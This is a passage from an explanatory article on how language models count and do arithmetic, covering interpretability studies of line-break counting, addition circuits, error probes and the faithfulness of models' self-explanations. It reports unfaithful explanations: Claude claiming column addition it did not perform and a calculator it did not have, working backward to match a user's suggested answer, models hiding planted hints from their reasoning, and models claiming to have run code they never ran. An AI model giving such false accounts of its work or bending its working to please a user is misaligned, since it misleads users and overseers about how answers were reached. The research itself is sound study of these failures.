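Logit lens results also suggested that the error arises in the late layers. For lists of 11, 13 or 15 words, the researchers supplied the leading "1" and looked at the second digit. In the two Qwen models and the one Gemma model they examined, the right digit scored higher in the middle layers, but the wrong one scored higher in the late layers. They tried to reverse this by multiplying the output of one late MLP by −0.5. To avoid picking a layer by luck, they chose it using half of the errors and measured the effect on the other half. The change corrected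 20% of the errors in Qwen 32B and 25% in Qwen 14B, but only 5.5% in Gemma. An early trial on Gemma had suggested 69%, but it used only eight selected errors. In Qwen, the change corrected 84 answers but made 182 correct ones wrong.

Telling the models to list the items before giving the number was much simpler and worked far better. With this prompt, Qwen 32B, Gemma 27B and OLMo were right at least 97% of the time. Listing gives the model a written tally to use, so this success isn't evidence that the model held the correct count internally when it gave its original answer. Qwen 32B and Gemma still made errors on odd lengths when the prompt asked how many arguments they would pass to a tool, so the problem can also arise when models use software.

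### A count that Claude keeps without being asked

The clearest evidence that a model uses an internal count comes from predicting line breaks, which models do well. Much of their training text, such as old emails and source code, has lines of limited width. To continue such text, a model has to predict where the next line break falls, although its input contains neither character counts nor a visible margin. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this.

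In one example, lines may have up to 50 characters, and the current line reads "element with atomic number 13, also called", which is 42 characters. The next word should be "aluminum", which takes nine more characters including the space before it, so the model has to start a new line. If the atomic number is 50 instead, the next word is "tin", which fits.

The model begins with the lengths of the tokens. Several attention units attend to the last line break and estimate how many characters have followed it, roughly by multiplying the number of tokens by an average length of four. They then correct for tokens longer or shorter than average. Their outputs add up to an estimate, which the next layer makes more precise.

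This estimate lies on a curve. The researchers averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150 and found that six dimensions captured 95% of the variation between these averages. In three of these dimensions, the counts form something like a spiral staircase. On a curve, neighbouring counts are close together but distinguishable, and all the values stay moderate. A straight line would need either an enormous range of values or very small steps between neighbouring counts, and giving each count its own dimension would require too many dimensions. A curve might explain why the probe that Ait Hou and colleagues trained on short lists failed on longer ones, though they did not test this.

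The model stores the width of earlier lines on a similar curve. Other attention units rotate one curve against the other so that the two line up when the current count is slightly below the line width. Each unit responds most strongly at a different distance from the margin, and together they indicate how many characters are left. Near the end of the network, the model combines this number with the length of the word it is about to write. The two quantities vary in almost independent directions, so a simple boundary separates the words that fit from those that don't.

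To test whether the model uses this count, Gurnee and colleagues removed the six dimensions from an early layer. Predictions became much worse where a line break came next and changed little elsewhere. For comparison, they also removed six random dimensions. In another test, they replaced the activations for 42 characters with the average for other counts, and the model changed its decision about the line break accordingly. The text was the same each time, so its position in the context can't explain the change.

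The researchers also found something like an optical illusion. In records of changes to source code, the characters "@@" mark a place where it can make sense to start counting. When the researchers put "@@" into ordinary prose without changing the length of the line, some of the counting units attended to it instead of the last line break, and the model got worse at predicting the new line. Most of the 180 other character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect. The illusion also affected the model's answers when they asked it directly which of two lines was shorter. Its explicit answers about length are therefore probably based on the same internal count, though they aren't always accurate.

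The count is approximate. Probes after the second layer were typically off by about five characters, and a model can place most line breaks correctly without being able to give the exact length of a line. The researchers first trained some simple probes for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly, such as a mixture of position and line width. These probes gave misleading results, and the researchers understood what to look for only after breaking the activations down by another method.

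T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) later looked for the same curve in open models, using 1,000 web documents wrapped at 150 characters per line. Gemma 2 9B predicted 78% of the line breaks, Qwen3 8B 63%, and the GPT-2 models only 12 to 20%. The averages for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B formed clear spirals, but GPT-2's did not. The count was most readable in the first two layers of Claude, but in later layers of every open model tested. Training data seems to matter more than size, because Pythia 410M predicted 64% of the breaks and the much larger GPT-2 XL only 20%.

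The reproduction also shows that a model doesn't necessarily make good use of a count that a probe can read. The probe's R² was 0.74 in Pythia 160M and 0.72 in Pythia 410M, but the smaller model predicted only 36% of the line breaks. T-Tech notes that its probes show correlation, not causation. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports that removing this kind of count at layer 5 of a model sharply increased line-breaking errors, especially on wide lines, while removing random dimensions had no effect.

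### Do models use the count when they fail?

The causal evidence about wrong answers is thinner. *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (Garcia, 2026) proposes that a model can have an accurate count that the final conversion into tokens can't use. The direction in which the activations vary with the count was almost at right angles to the directions that raise the digits' scores, as random directions would be. On this view, the model never translates the count into a digit, so no late block needs to overwrite it.

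Garcia adjusted only the nine rows for digits in the final conversion. Accuracy then reached 61 to 100%, depending on the task, when the model could choose only among digits. Lightly retraining the attention parts raised accuracy on another counting task from 9% to 72%. The information must therefore have been in the activations. But retraining can teach a model to use information it had ignored, so these gains don't show that the count influenced the original answers.

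Dai and Fan tested that influence in six open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, using the rows of identical items described earlier. They shifted the part of the activations that varies with the count. In three models, a shift equivalent to one item changed the stated number by 0.2 to 0.5, while random shifts had little effect. The other three models did not respond. On rows too long for a model to count reliably, the effect fell to 0.1 or less. In all six models, the count also became harder to read at the last layer as the rows grew longer. Early layers still contained a rough signal of size, but later layers no longer turned it into an exact number. A model that miscounts a long row may therefore have no exact count internally.

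These researchers probed wrong counts only in open models, most of them small or mid-sized by the standards of 2026. Outsiders can't run the same tests on the leading closed models, because probes and ablation require access to the activations. For those models, behaviour gives only hints, such as the errors of exactly 100 that Gemini 3.7 Flash made on long rows.

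## Why do models make arithmetic errors?

In the invented hotel chat, the model added 268 and 157 and wrote 425 without any working. It had to receive the two amounts as tokens, combine them within its layers, and begin the answer with the hundreds digit, which a person adding on paper works out last. Any of these can go wrong. In longer calculations, a single wrong step can also spoil the result.

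### How numbers become tokens

Tokenizers differ in how they divide numbers. GPT-3's developers derived its tokens purely from frequencies in text, so some three-digit numbers had their own token and others did not. Later developers imposed rules for splitting numbers. In Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, every digit is a separate token. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 have a token for every string of one, two or three digits, and their tokenizer splits longer numbers into groups of three digits, starting from the left.

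Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, studied how this grouping affects addition. One of their examples is 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536.

| | Grouped from the left | Grouped from the right |
|---|---|---|
| First number | 830 208 0 | 8 302 080 |
| Second number | 352 945 6 | 3 529 456 |
| Sum | 118 315 36 | 11 831 536 |

If the numbers in 8302080 + 3529456 are split into groups of three digits from the right, the tokens line up: 080 + 456 gives 536, 302 + 529 gives 831, and 8 + 3 gives 11. If they are split from the left, 830 + 352 gives 1182, which is too long for a three-digit token, so the answer's first token is 118. The leftover 2 moves to the start of the next token, where a carry from 208 + 945 turns it into a 3.

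The researchers could send the models only text, not tokens, so they used commas to make the tokenizer group digits from the right. They tested numbers of seven to nine digits and gave eight solved examples with each problem. The March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 got 75.6% right without commas and 97.8% with them, and GPT-4 improved from 84.4% to 98.9%. Other separators, such as #, worked about as well, so familiarity with commas doesn't explain the gain. Separators that grouped the digits from the left didn't help, so the extra tokens weren't the cause either.

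When the numbers were written without commas, GPT-3.5 failed mainly on problems where the sum had more digits than either number, getting only 8.25% of them right. In nearly all of its wrong answers to these problems, the first three digits were correct and the fourth was wrong. Grouping digits in threes from the left puts the fourth digit at the start of the second token.

But misaligned groups can't be the whole explanation. When Singh and Strouse had the model add a seven-digit and an eight-digit number, the groups didn't line up either, yet the model did well unless the sum was longer than both numbers.

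Asking GPT-3.5 to repeat the problem with commas before answering restored nearly all of the lost accuracy. Asking it to put commas only in the answer helped much less. The model could regroup the digits in writing but apparently did not do so within a forward pass. The difference between the two groupings was smaller in GPT-4, especially in the June 2023 version, and grew again in GPT-4 Turbo, though all of these models are now old.

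### The first digit can depend on the last

On paper, people add from right to left because each column may carry a 1 to the column on its left. A model writes the leftmost digit first. 4567 + 5432 is 9999, but 4567 + 5433 is 10000. Changing the last digit of one number changes every digit of the answer, so a model that writes the answer directly must work out all the carries before it writes its first token.

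Few sums have a carry that passes through many columns. A carry can pass through a column only if the column's two digits add up to 9, which happens one time in ten with random digits. A model could therefore get most leading digits right by using only the next one or two columns to the right, and it would fail mainly on sums where several columns in a row add up to 9. Singh and Strouse mention earlier work in which models added more accurately when they wrote the answer in reverse, so that they worked out each carry before the digit that depended on it.

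Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Readout*, found evidence that a model can have the complete answer before it writes anything. They gave Gemma 4 12B additions and subtractions with results from 0 to 99 and told it to write only the result. Gemma writes one digit per token. They separated the activations at the last token of the prompt, late in the network, into a part that largely determined the next digit and a part that identified the full number but had little effect on that digit.

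They then mixed activations from different problems. For example, while the model was working on 17 + 14, they inserted the part that determines the next digit from a problem whose answer was 52, and the other part from a problem whose answer was 57. In such tests, the model wrote the equivalent of 57 in 69% of cases and the equivalent of 52 in only 4%. The units digit must already have been in the activations before the model wrote the tens digit. The researchers used only problems that the model normally solved, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when it makes a mistake.

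Singh and Strouse found no relation between the number of carries and GPT-3.5's accuracy on sums where the answer had no more digits than the longer number. But nearly all of its errors on these sums were off by one in the last digit of a token, which is where a missed carry from the next token would appear. Carries within a token seem to have caused few errors.

### Numbers on a helix

Interpretability research tries to work out what a network's internal parts do, including how they combine two numbers. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) examined three models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia 6.9B got 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B got 98.0%. Each number was a single token.

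In all three models, the activations for a number a lay close to a shape that nine quantities describe: a itself, and the pair

cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T)

for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. Each pair places the number on a circle that repeats every T steps. On the circle with T = 2, all even numbers share one point, and on the circle with T = 10, numbers with the same last digit coincide. A circle combined with a straight line makes a helix, and the researchers use the word for the whole structure.

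On a circle, adding numbers means adding angles. With T = 10, each unit is 36 degrees, so 7 is at 252 degrees and 8 is at 288. These add up to 540 degrees, or one full turn plus 180, which is the position of 5, the last digit of 15. With T = 100, each unit is 3.6 degrees, so 27 is at 97.2 degrees and 58 is at 208.8. These add up to 306 degrees, the position of 85.

Kantamneni and Tegmark traced this process in GPT-J, which has 28 layers. Attention units, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for both numbers to the last token. The MLPs of layers 14 to 18 use them to build a helix for the sum, and later MLPs convert it into scores for possible answers. Replacing a number's activations with the nine-quantity approximation restored the right answer's score about 86% as well as the real activations did. Removing the helix did about as much damage as removing all of the layer's activations.

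Representing numbers only as points on a straight line would be too imprecise for addition. The researchers fitted a line to GPT-J's activations for the numbers 0 to 99, and the fit was almost perfect (R² = 0.997). But adding numbers by their positions on the line gave the right answer less than 20% of the time for sums below 100, while GPT-J was right more than 80% of the time. Also placing numbers on circles makes small errors less harmful, because numbers with different last digits are far apart on the small circles.

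How the MLPs combine the two helices remains unclear. The formula cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b would combine them, but the researchers couldn't isolate this calculation in the network.

### Many narrow rules

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) also studied GPT-J and Pythia 6.9B, along with two Llama 3 models, but looked at individual neurons (single units inside an MLP). It found that about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to explain most of a model's arithmetic, and that many of these neurons responded to a simple pattern in the numbers.

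One neuron in Llama 3 8B responds to subtractions with results between 150 and 180, such as 226 − 68 = 158, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Another may respond whenever the first number is even. Many such neurons each raise the score of 158 a little, so it ends up with the highest score even though no single neuron determines the answer. The paper calls this a "bag of heuristics".

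The researchers sorted 91% of the important neurons by type of rule. When they switched off all the neurons of one type, accuracy on problems to which that rule applied fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. It fell less on other problems. Many answers were still correct, evidently because of the remaining rules. In Pythia, switching off 25 relevant neurons per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero. The rules developed gradually during training, and there was no sign that they had replaced an earlier method.

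Nikankin and colleagues also compared 50 problems that Llama 3 8B got right with 50 that it got wrong. Slightly more rules applied to the problems it got wrong, though the researchers had expected fewer. But in total, those rules gave the correct answer somewhat weaker support. So having a relevant rule isn't enough if its neuron fails to respond or supports the wrong numbers.

### Do the two accounts conflict?

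Kantamneni and Tegmark describe a general algorithm, while Nikankin and colleagues describe memorised rules that happen to cover most cases. They studied two of the same models, so the choice of models doesn't explain the disagreement.

Much of the disagreement over whether models do arithmetic with separate rules or with rotations may come from whether neurons are described singly or together. A neuron that responds to even numbers could be using the circle with a period of 2, and one that responds to results between 150 and 180 could be using the line or a circle with a long period. Kantamneni and Tegmark described the inputs of GPT-J's important neurons as combinations of waves with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. When they substituted these descriptions for the real inputs, the model kept about three quarters of its performance. So neurons that look like separate rules when examined one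 at a time may together carry out something close to a rotation. Anthropic's researchers found a similar combination of processes in Claude, where one pathway estimates the size of 36 + 59 and another determines its last digit.

Accounts still differ on how much the helix explains. Nikankin and colleagues regard the periodic patterns as only part of the mechanism, and newer evidence supports this view. When Juan and colleagues intervened only on the directions that best matched such patterns, they recovered 84% of the full effect in Llama 3.1 8B but only 23% in Gemma 4 12B. Tokenization may contribute to the difference, since Llama stores a number below 1,000 in one token and Gemma splits it into digits. Nikankin and colleagues warn that models with single-digit tokens might work differently from the ones they studied.

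*Addition in Four Movements* (Yan, 2025) examines at which of Llama 3 8B's 32 layers each piece of information about a sum becomes readable. Linear probes could recognise the form of a sum, such as a + a, in the earlier layers. Carries and the total became readable between about layers 14 and 19, and the separate digits of the result only later. With the logit lens, the right answer first ranked top between layers 23 and 31. Nikankin and colleagues could also read the answer from about layer 16 onwards.

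If the model added from right to left, as people do on paper, the units carry should become readable before the hundreds carry, but Yan's probes read all the carries almost perfectly by layer 19. The probes don't prove that the model uses carries at all. Two digits produce a carry when they add up to 10 or more, and a linear probe could compute this if the activations contain the digits in a suitable form. The carry might become readable only because attention has brought both numbers to the last token.

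These experiments all found that attention brings the numbers together and later MLPs produce the answer. None found a procedure like the column addition that models often describe when asked how they got a result.

GPT-J's errors also look different from a schoolchild's. When it gave a wrong number, the answer was exactly 10 too low in 45.7% of cases and 10 too high in 27.9%. Kantamneni and Tegmark attribute this to the final scores, which rise and fall with a period of 10, so numbers 10 away from the right answer also score highly. A general bias toward smaller numbers explains why the answer is more often too low. The low answers don't appear to come from forgotten carries, since answers 10 too low were not significantly more common when the units digits called for a carry.

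### How errors add up in long multiplication

The errors so far arose in a single step, but a model that writes out its working has many steps to get right. To calculate 347 × 268 by long multiplication, the model multiplies each digit of one number by each digit of the other, which makes nine small products. It then adds the rows 2,776, 20,820 and 69,400 to get 92,996. If it writes 7 × 8 as 54, the wrong digit stays in the context and later passes build on it, so the first row becomes 2,774 and the final answer 92,994, even if every other step is right.

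Multiplying two numbers of n digits takes n² small products and up to 2n columns of addition. If the model gets each of these steps right with probability p, the chance of an error-free calculation is

p^(n² + 2n)

The table gives this chance for two assumed values of p.

| Digits in each number | Steps | 99% accuracy per step | 99.9% accuracy per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15 | 86% | 98.5% |
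| 10 | 120 | 30% | 89% |
| 20 | 440 | 1% | 64% |

The formula assumes that the model never corrects itself and that the steps are independent, so a mistake in one doesn't change the chance of a mistake in another. Real mistakes probably cluster. One calculation may have ten wrong steps in a row because the model lost its place, while another has none. For the same average accuracy, clustering makes error-free calculations more common than the table suggests. But accuracy per step may fall as the working gets longer, much as Gemma 2 lost its place in long lists. Still, the table shows why a small gain in accuracy per step can make a large difference to long calculations.

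### Does fixed computation set a limit?

Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations On Some Basic Limitations of Transformer-Based Language Models*, argue that some tasks are beyond language models however well developers train them. They base this on the claim that the amount of computation a model performs depends on the length of the input, not its difficulty. On their computer, Llama 3.2 3B performed 109,243,372,873 operations for every 17-token input, whether the input was a question about renewable energy or an equation to solve.

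Sikka and Sikka estimate that a model's computation is roughly N² · d for N tokens and embeddings of d numbers. A theorem Hartmanis and Stearns proved in 1965 implies that some problems need more steps than any such limit allows. Sikka and Sikka conclude that a model can answer these problems correctly only by accident, and that another model can't reliably check the answer. One of their examples is confirming that a given route through 20 cities is the shortest. Comparing it with every alternative would mean checking about 10¹⁷ routes.

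This limit hardly matters for ordinary arithmetic. Multiplying two n-digit numbers by long multiplication takes about n² steps, far fewer than N² · d when the digits are in the prompt. Even the paper's example of matrix multiplication is doubtful. Two n-by-n matrices (tables of numbers) take up at least 2n² tokens, so N² is at least 4n⁴, while the standard method needs only about n³ multiplications. When a single pass fails at long multiplication, the more likely reasons are that it has few layers in which to perform steps one after another and that training has not taught it a reliable method.

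As with counting, a chain of thought adds computation. Sikka and Sikka doubt that this solves the problem. Each pass is still limited, they argue, so a single step may be too hard, and models can't write nearly enough tokens for many complex tasks. They offer this as an intuition, and cite work by Apple researchers in which reasoning models' accuracy collapsed on larger versions of the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle whose solution grows exponentially with the number of disks. Their objection about tokens applies to the 10¹⁷ routes, but multiplying two 20-digit numbers takes only about 440 small steps, which a model can easily write out.

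A model can call a code interpreter to calculate 347 × 268. Sikka and Sikka accept that composite systems can reduce the limitations they describe. The model still has to choose the right operation and copy the numbers correctly. It also has to actually run the code, which models sometimes claim to have done when they have not.

### Reading an error from the activations

If a model's activations show that it is likely to get a sum wrong, software could send the sum to a calculator or ask the model to try again. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, tested whether such a signal exists in Gemma 2 2B. They used sums of two three-digit numbers with results below 1,000, and read the activations at the equals sign, just before the answer. Half of the 800 sums were ones the model got wrong.

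The researchers trained some probes to predict the hundreds digit that the model was about to write, and others to predict the correct one. They chose this digit because most of the model's errors involved it. In the last layers, the best probes of both kinds were right more than 90% of the time. The model's own answer was wrong in half the cases, so a probe for the correct digit couldn't have reached 90% just by detecting what the model was about to write. Even if it was right on every sum the model solved, it must also have been right on about 80% of the sums the model got wrong.

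The probes might have learned to add the two numbers themselves. To check this, Sun and colleagues trained probes to read the numbers' digits at layer 5, and these were 88 to 100% accurate. If the probes could add, they should have found the result in the early layers too, but they could read it only in much later ones. The researchers think the activations are more likely to contain partial, noisy information about the right answer than a clean copy of it, and that a probe can use this information better than the model does.

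Some error detectors compared the predictions of the two kinds of probe, while others used a single probe trained to predict whether the model would be right. Most of these detectors were more than 90% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. Detectors trained on plain sums were also about 85% accurate on the written steps of word problems. These problems involved only addition, and the model had to write each step as an equation, so they were tidier than most real reasoning.

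Correcting the errors was harder. The researchers tested a detector on 685 steps from word problems, and it flagged 178 wrong steps and 22 right ones. For each flagged step, they told the model that the step looked suspicious and asked it to redo the calculation. The model corrected 21 of the 178 wrong steps (11.8%) and left all 22 right ones unchanged. When the message was more forceful, the model corrected fewer errors and got one of the right steps wrong. Asking a model to repeat a calculation evidently does little if it uses the same faulty method again. Sending flagged steps to a calculator would be a better use of the detector's signal, though outside software can read that signal only if it has access to the model's activations.

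### Arithmetic in 2025 and 2026

Leading models now solve mathematical problems far harder than long multiplication. In September 2026, QbitAI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems. That score is weak evidence about arithmetic done in one step, because a model can reason at length about these research problems and correct its mistakes along the way. Dai and Fan's counting tests showed that mathematical ability doesn't guarantee accuracy on simple exact tasks.

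Small open models still made many mistakes in plain addition in 2025. Yan tested four of them on numbers of one to six digits. Llama 3 8B got 97.3% right, Mistral 7B 85.0%, Qwen3 8B 83.4% and Qwen 2.5 7B 60.6%. Mistral gives every digit its own token, which avoids the misaligned groups that Singh and Strouse described, but it did worse than Llama, which groups digits. Separate digits therefore don't guarantee accuracy. The models also differ in their training, so these results don't show which tokenizer is better.

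How a user can check a figure depends on how the model produced it. If the model wrote out its working, the user can check each step, any of which may be wrong. If the model used a code interpreter, the user can check the tool call. If the model wrote the total immediately, there is no working or tool call to check, and the surest check is to redo the sum with a calculator.

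## When a model explains how it did a sum, is the explanation true?

When a chatbot gives a total without showing its working, the user can ask how it got there. In the hotel chat, the chatbot told the clerk that it had used column addition, adding the units first and carrying a one. Checking such an explanation requires independent evidence of what the network did. Anthropic's researchers obtained evidence of this kind in 2025 for one small sum.

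### How Claude added 36 and 59

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Most of the model's neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret, so the researchers trained a substitute for its MLPs, made of 30 million units called features. Only a few features are active at a time, and many respond to something a person can name, such as Texas or a number ending in 6.

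For each prompt, they calculated how much every active feature contributed to later features and to the answer. They then dropped the weak connections and grouped similar features by hand. The resulting attribution graph is something like a wiring diagram for a single prompt. To find out what the features involved in addition respond to, they also gave the model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and recorded which ones activated each feature.

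In the graph for 36 + 59, one pathway estimates the size of the total. A feature for adding a number near 57 activates another for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which activates a feature for totals near 92. A second pathway uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to activate a feature for totals ending in 5. The two pathways run in parallel and meet late in the network. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so the rough estimate of 92 is enough to pick out 95.

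Lindsey and colleagues also found the feature for 6 + 9 active in text that contains no sum. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which began in 1960, the model has to predict the year of publication, 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 + 9 with one for 9 + 9, the model predicted 1998. The last digit changed as expected if this pathway determines it. In the sum itself, suppressing the features for the final 6 changed the answer to 98 but left the tens digit intact. Suppressing those for the final 9 gave 91, which no simple rule explains.

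The researchers then asked Claude for the sum in a chat. Claude answered 95, and when asked how it had got that, it replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. The researchers also traced how it produced 95 in this chat and found the same set of features as in the bare sum, so a change of method between the two prompts doesn't explain the mismatch.

Claude's account is partly right, since the network does combine the 6 and the 9. But the graph contains no carried 1 and no step that adds 3, 5 and 1. The tens digit comes from an estimate of the total, which the network makes while it works out the last digit.

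### What the tracing leaves out

An attribution graph describes the substitute network, which may reach the same output as Claude through different steps. Whatever the substitute fails to reproduce appears in the graph as an error term that nobody can interpret. The method also takes attention patterns as given, so it can trace what information attention moved to a position but not why attention moved that information. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples are among the successes.

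A carrying step could therefore be hidden in the part of the computation that the method misses, but the experiments with replaced and suppressed features make it unlikely that the model relies mainly on such a step. Results from other methods also suggest this, because neither the helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark found in GPT-J nor the narrow rules that Nikankin and colleagues described resemble column addition.

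*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) addresses the worry that the substitute network created the pattern. It traces addition in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct through the model's own neurons and reports that some respond to the last digit of the total and others to its tens digit. A neuron for the tens digit must somehow account for any carry, so this result doesn't show that Llama adds without carrying. Outsiders can use the software described in Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) to make attribution graphs for open models, but not for Claude.

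### Why the account and the calculation differ

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that a model learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people have written, but has to learn to add without such guidance. Ordinary training rewards the right total regardless of how the model computes it, and doesn't check whether the model's explanation matches its method.

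The total and the explanation also come from different forward passes. A single pass can produce 95, and the explanation takes a few dozen more. These later passes can still attend to the activations from the sum. But Eftekharizadeh (2026) points out in *What Would Falsify It?* that nothing guarantees a model uses those activations when it explains itself. It could construct a plausible explanation from the answer alone.

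The later passes also do arithmetic. When the model writes that 6 + 9 = 15, it works out the 15 at that point. A correct explanation is good evidence that the model can do column addition in writing, but poor evidence of how it reached the total a moment earlier.

### Justifications and causes

It might be unfair to call Claude's explanation false. A teacher who asks a pupil "how did you get that?" usually wants working that shows why the answer is right, and Claude gives this in valid steps that are easy to check. A clerk checking a refund has more use for a correct column addition than for a list of the model's internal features.

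People also give reasons that had little to do with what they did. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a study in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right. None mentioned its position, and when the researchers asked about it, nearly all denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their own behaviour with the same everyday theories that an observer would apply to it. Blandfort and Pawar found something similar in language models, whose forecasts about themselves were no better than their forecasts about AI agents in general.

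The comparison makes the mismatch less strange, but it doesn't make Claude's account true. Claude described, in the past tense, steps that, on the available evidence, did not happen. A reader who believed its account of carrying would expect more errors in sums that need a carry. But in GPT-J, whose totals were often exactly 10 too low, Kantamneni and Tegmark found no significant link between those errors and carries. So a justification can help a user check one answer, but the user can't rely on it to predict the model's other mistakes.

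A justification can also hide a cause that the user would want to know about. Column addition and the two pathways both lead to 95, so confusing them does little harm. A false explanation can do more harm when a model picks an answer because of something irrelevant in the prompt and then gives a plausible reason for it.

### Influences that explanations omit

Researchers study such cases by planting an influence in the prompt, confirming that it changes the answer, and checking whether the explanation mentions it. In one version of the experiment in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) rearranged the solved examples in the prompt so that the right answer was always (A). In another, the user suggested an answer. Influences like these lowered the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 by as much as 36 percentage points on a set of reasoning tasks.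 The models wrote out their reasoning before answering, but only one of the 426 explanations that supported a biased answer mentioned the influence.

Those models are old, and their developers had not trained them to reason at length. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) tested models that had such training. The researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain option. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its chain of thought 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. These rates are much higher than Turpin and colleagues found, though the hints and questions also differed.

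Eftekharizadeh studied explanations that models gave after answering. Each of 2,116 multiple-choice questions began with a claim that a domain expert had concluded a certain option was correct, but that option was always wrong. After the model answered, Eftekharizadeh used a second prompt to ask why it had chosen its answer. Eftekharizadeh also ran every question without the claim to measure its effect.

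| | Qwen3 1.7B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in choosing the expert's option (percentage points) | 68.3 | 63.8 | 65.0 |
| Explanations that cite the expert, all questions | 1.75% | 0.43% | 6.43% |
| The same, when the model followed the expert | 1.84% | 0.53% | 3.12% |
| The same, when the model did not follow the expert | 1.12% | 0.00% | 16.70% |

Qwen3 8B cited the expert about five times as often when it had rejected the expert's opinion as when it had followed it. No other model showed this pattern, and Eftekharizadeh doesn't explain it. In this model at least, citing the expert was a poor sign that the expert's opinion had determined the answer.

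An expert's opinion is a respectable reason for choosing an answer, so a preference for good justifications can't easily explain these omissions. The low rates depend partly on the set-up. The models were small and ran with extended reasoning switched off. The prompt ended with "Because", which encourages a reason about the subject of the question, and the explanations stopped after 48 tokens. Eftekharizadeh's search program missed eight mentions of the expert, seven of them because the text broke off just before the key word, so longer explanations might contain more mentions.

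### Working that comes before the answer

A chain of thought can influence the answer that follows it, unlike an explanation written afterward. But the written steps may still misrepresent how the model arrived at them.

Lindsey and colleagues compared three examples from Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one, the model needed the square root of 0.64, and the attribution graph showed it computing the square root of 64, which matched its written working. In another, it needed the cosine of 23423, which it can't work out directly, and it claimed to have used a calculator, although it had none. The graph contained no sign of a real calculation, though the method could have missed one.

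In the third example, the model again needed the cosine of 23423, but the user said they had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The last step was to multiply the cosine by 5. The graph showed the model dividing 4 by 5 and writing 0.8 as the cosine, so that multiplying by 5 would give the user's answer. Suppressing the features for 4, 5 or division by 5 made 0.8 less likely.

The researchers then changed the user's suggested answer. In the cosine problem, the model changed its working each time to reach the new suggestion. In the square root problem, it kept finding that the root of 64 is 8, whatever the user suggested. Anyone can run this kind of test without access to the activations, by changing the suspected influence and checking whether the supposedly independent steps change too. The test can show that working follows a hint, but not which method produced a correct sum such as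 36 + 59.

### Evidence that an explanation draws on the cause

When an explanation omits the expert's opinion, readers can't tell from the text whether the model ignored the opinion while explaining itself or used it without mentioning it. Eftekharizadeh therefore looked inside the networks, and argues that three common kinds of internal evidence can also mislead. Each needs a control that keeps the procedure as similar as possible but removes the information about which option the expert named.

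One approach is to look for a few components that account for most of the expert's effect and compare them with random components of the same type from the same layers. In an early trial on answers that used a more explicit cue, 24 of 476 components recovered 91% of the effect, 2.85 times as much as the random ones did. In explanations, the effect was too weak to pass a threshold fixed in advance.

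Another method is to copy activations from the run that produced the answer into the run that explains it. In one trial, this moved the word probabilities at the start of the explanation by 0.194 on the study's scale, but activations from a run in which the expert had named a different option moved them by 0.189. Nearly all of the effect came from inserting activations from another run, regardless of what they represented, so it is little evidence that the explanation uses the original decision.

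The third kind of evidence is a direction in the activations from which a simple formula can recover the expert's choice. In Llama 3.2 3B, the formula recovered it almost perfectly (R² of about 0.95). Erasing that direction had a measurable effect on the explanation, 0.28% as large as the effect of changing the expert's choice in the prompt. Eftekharizadeh then fitted another direction by the same procedure but with scrambled labels, so that it no longer represented the expert's choice. Erasing this second direction had 61 to 76% as much effect as erasing the first. The result would have passed a less demanding control that used a random direction adjusted to the typical spread of the activations.

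Eftekharizadeh set the criteria before the final tests. An effect had to be clearly different from zero, and the control had to reproduce less than half of it and have almost no effect of its own. None of the three models in the table met these criteria. A smaller model, Llama 3.2 1B, met them in one test, but the edits to its activations were roughly 3 and 12 times as large as those in the two controls, and this could explain the difference. A failed test leaves a link between explanation and cause unproven but still possible, because the model might use the expert's opinion through a part of the network that the experiments did not touch.

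We can apply the same standard to 36 + 59. Suppose researchers could make the network reach 95 by a different method. If Claude's explanation depends on the method the network uses, the explanation should change to match the new method, and irrelevant edits of the same size should not change it. If Claude still described carrying the one, its explanation would not depend on the method.

### Training models to explain their computations

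Researchers can supply the examples of self-description that ordinary training lacks, as Geiping did for router choices. For *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2026), Li, Guo and colleagues ran interpretability experiments on a model, turned the results into questions and answers, and trained models on them. Some questions were about what kind of text activates a given feature. Others were about how the output for "Paris is the capital of" would change if activations from a sentence about Rome replaced some of the originals, or whether removing a hint from a multiple-choice question would change the answer, and to what.

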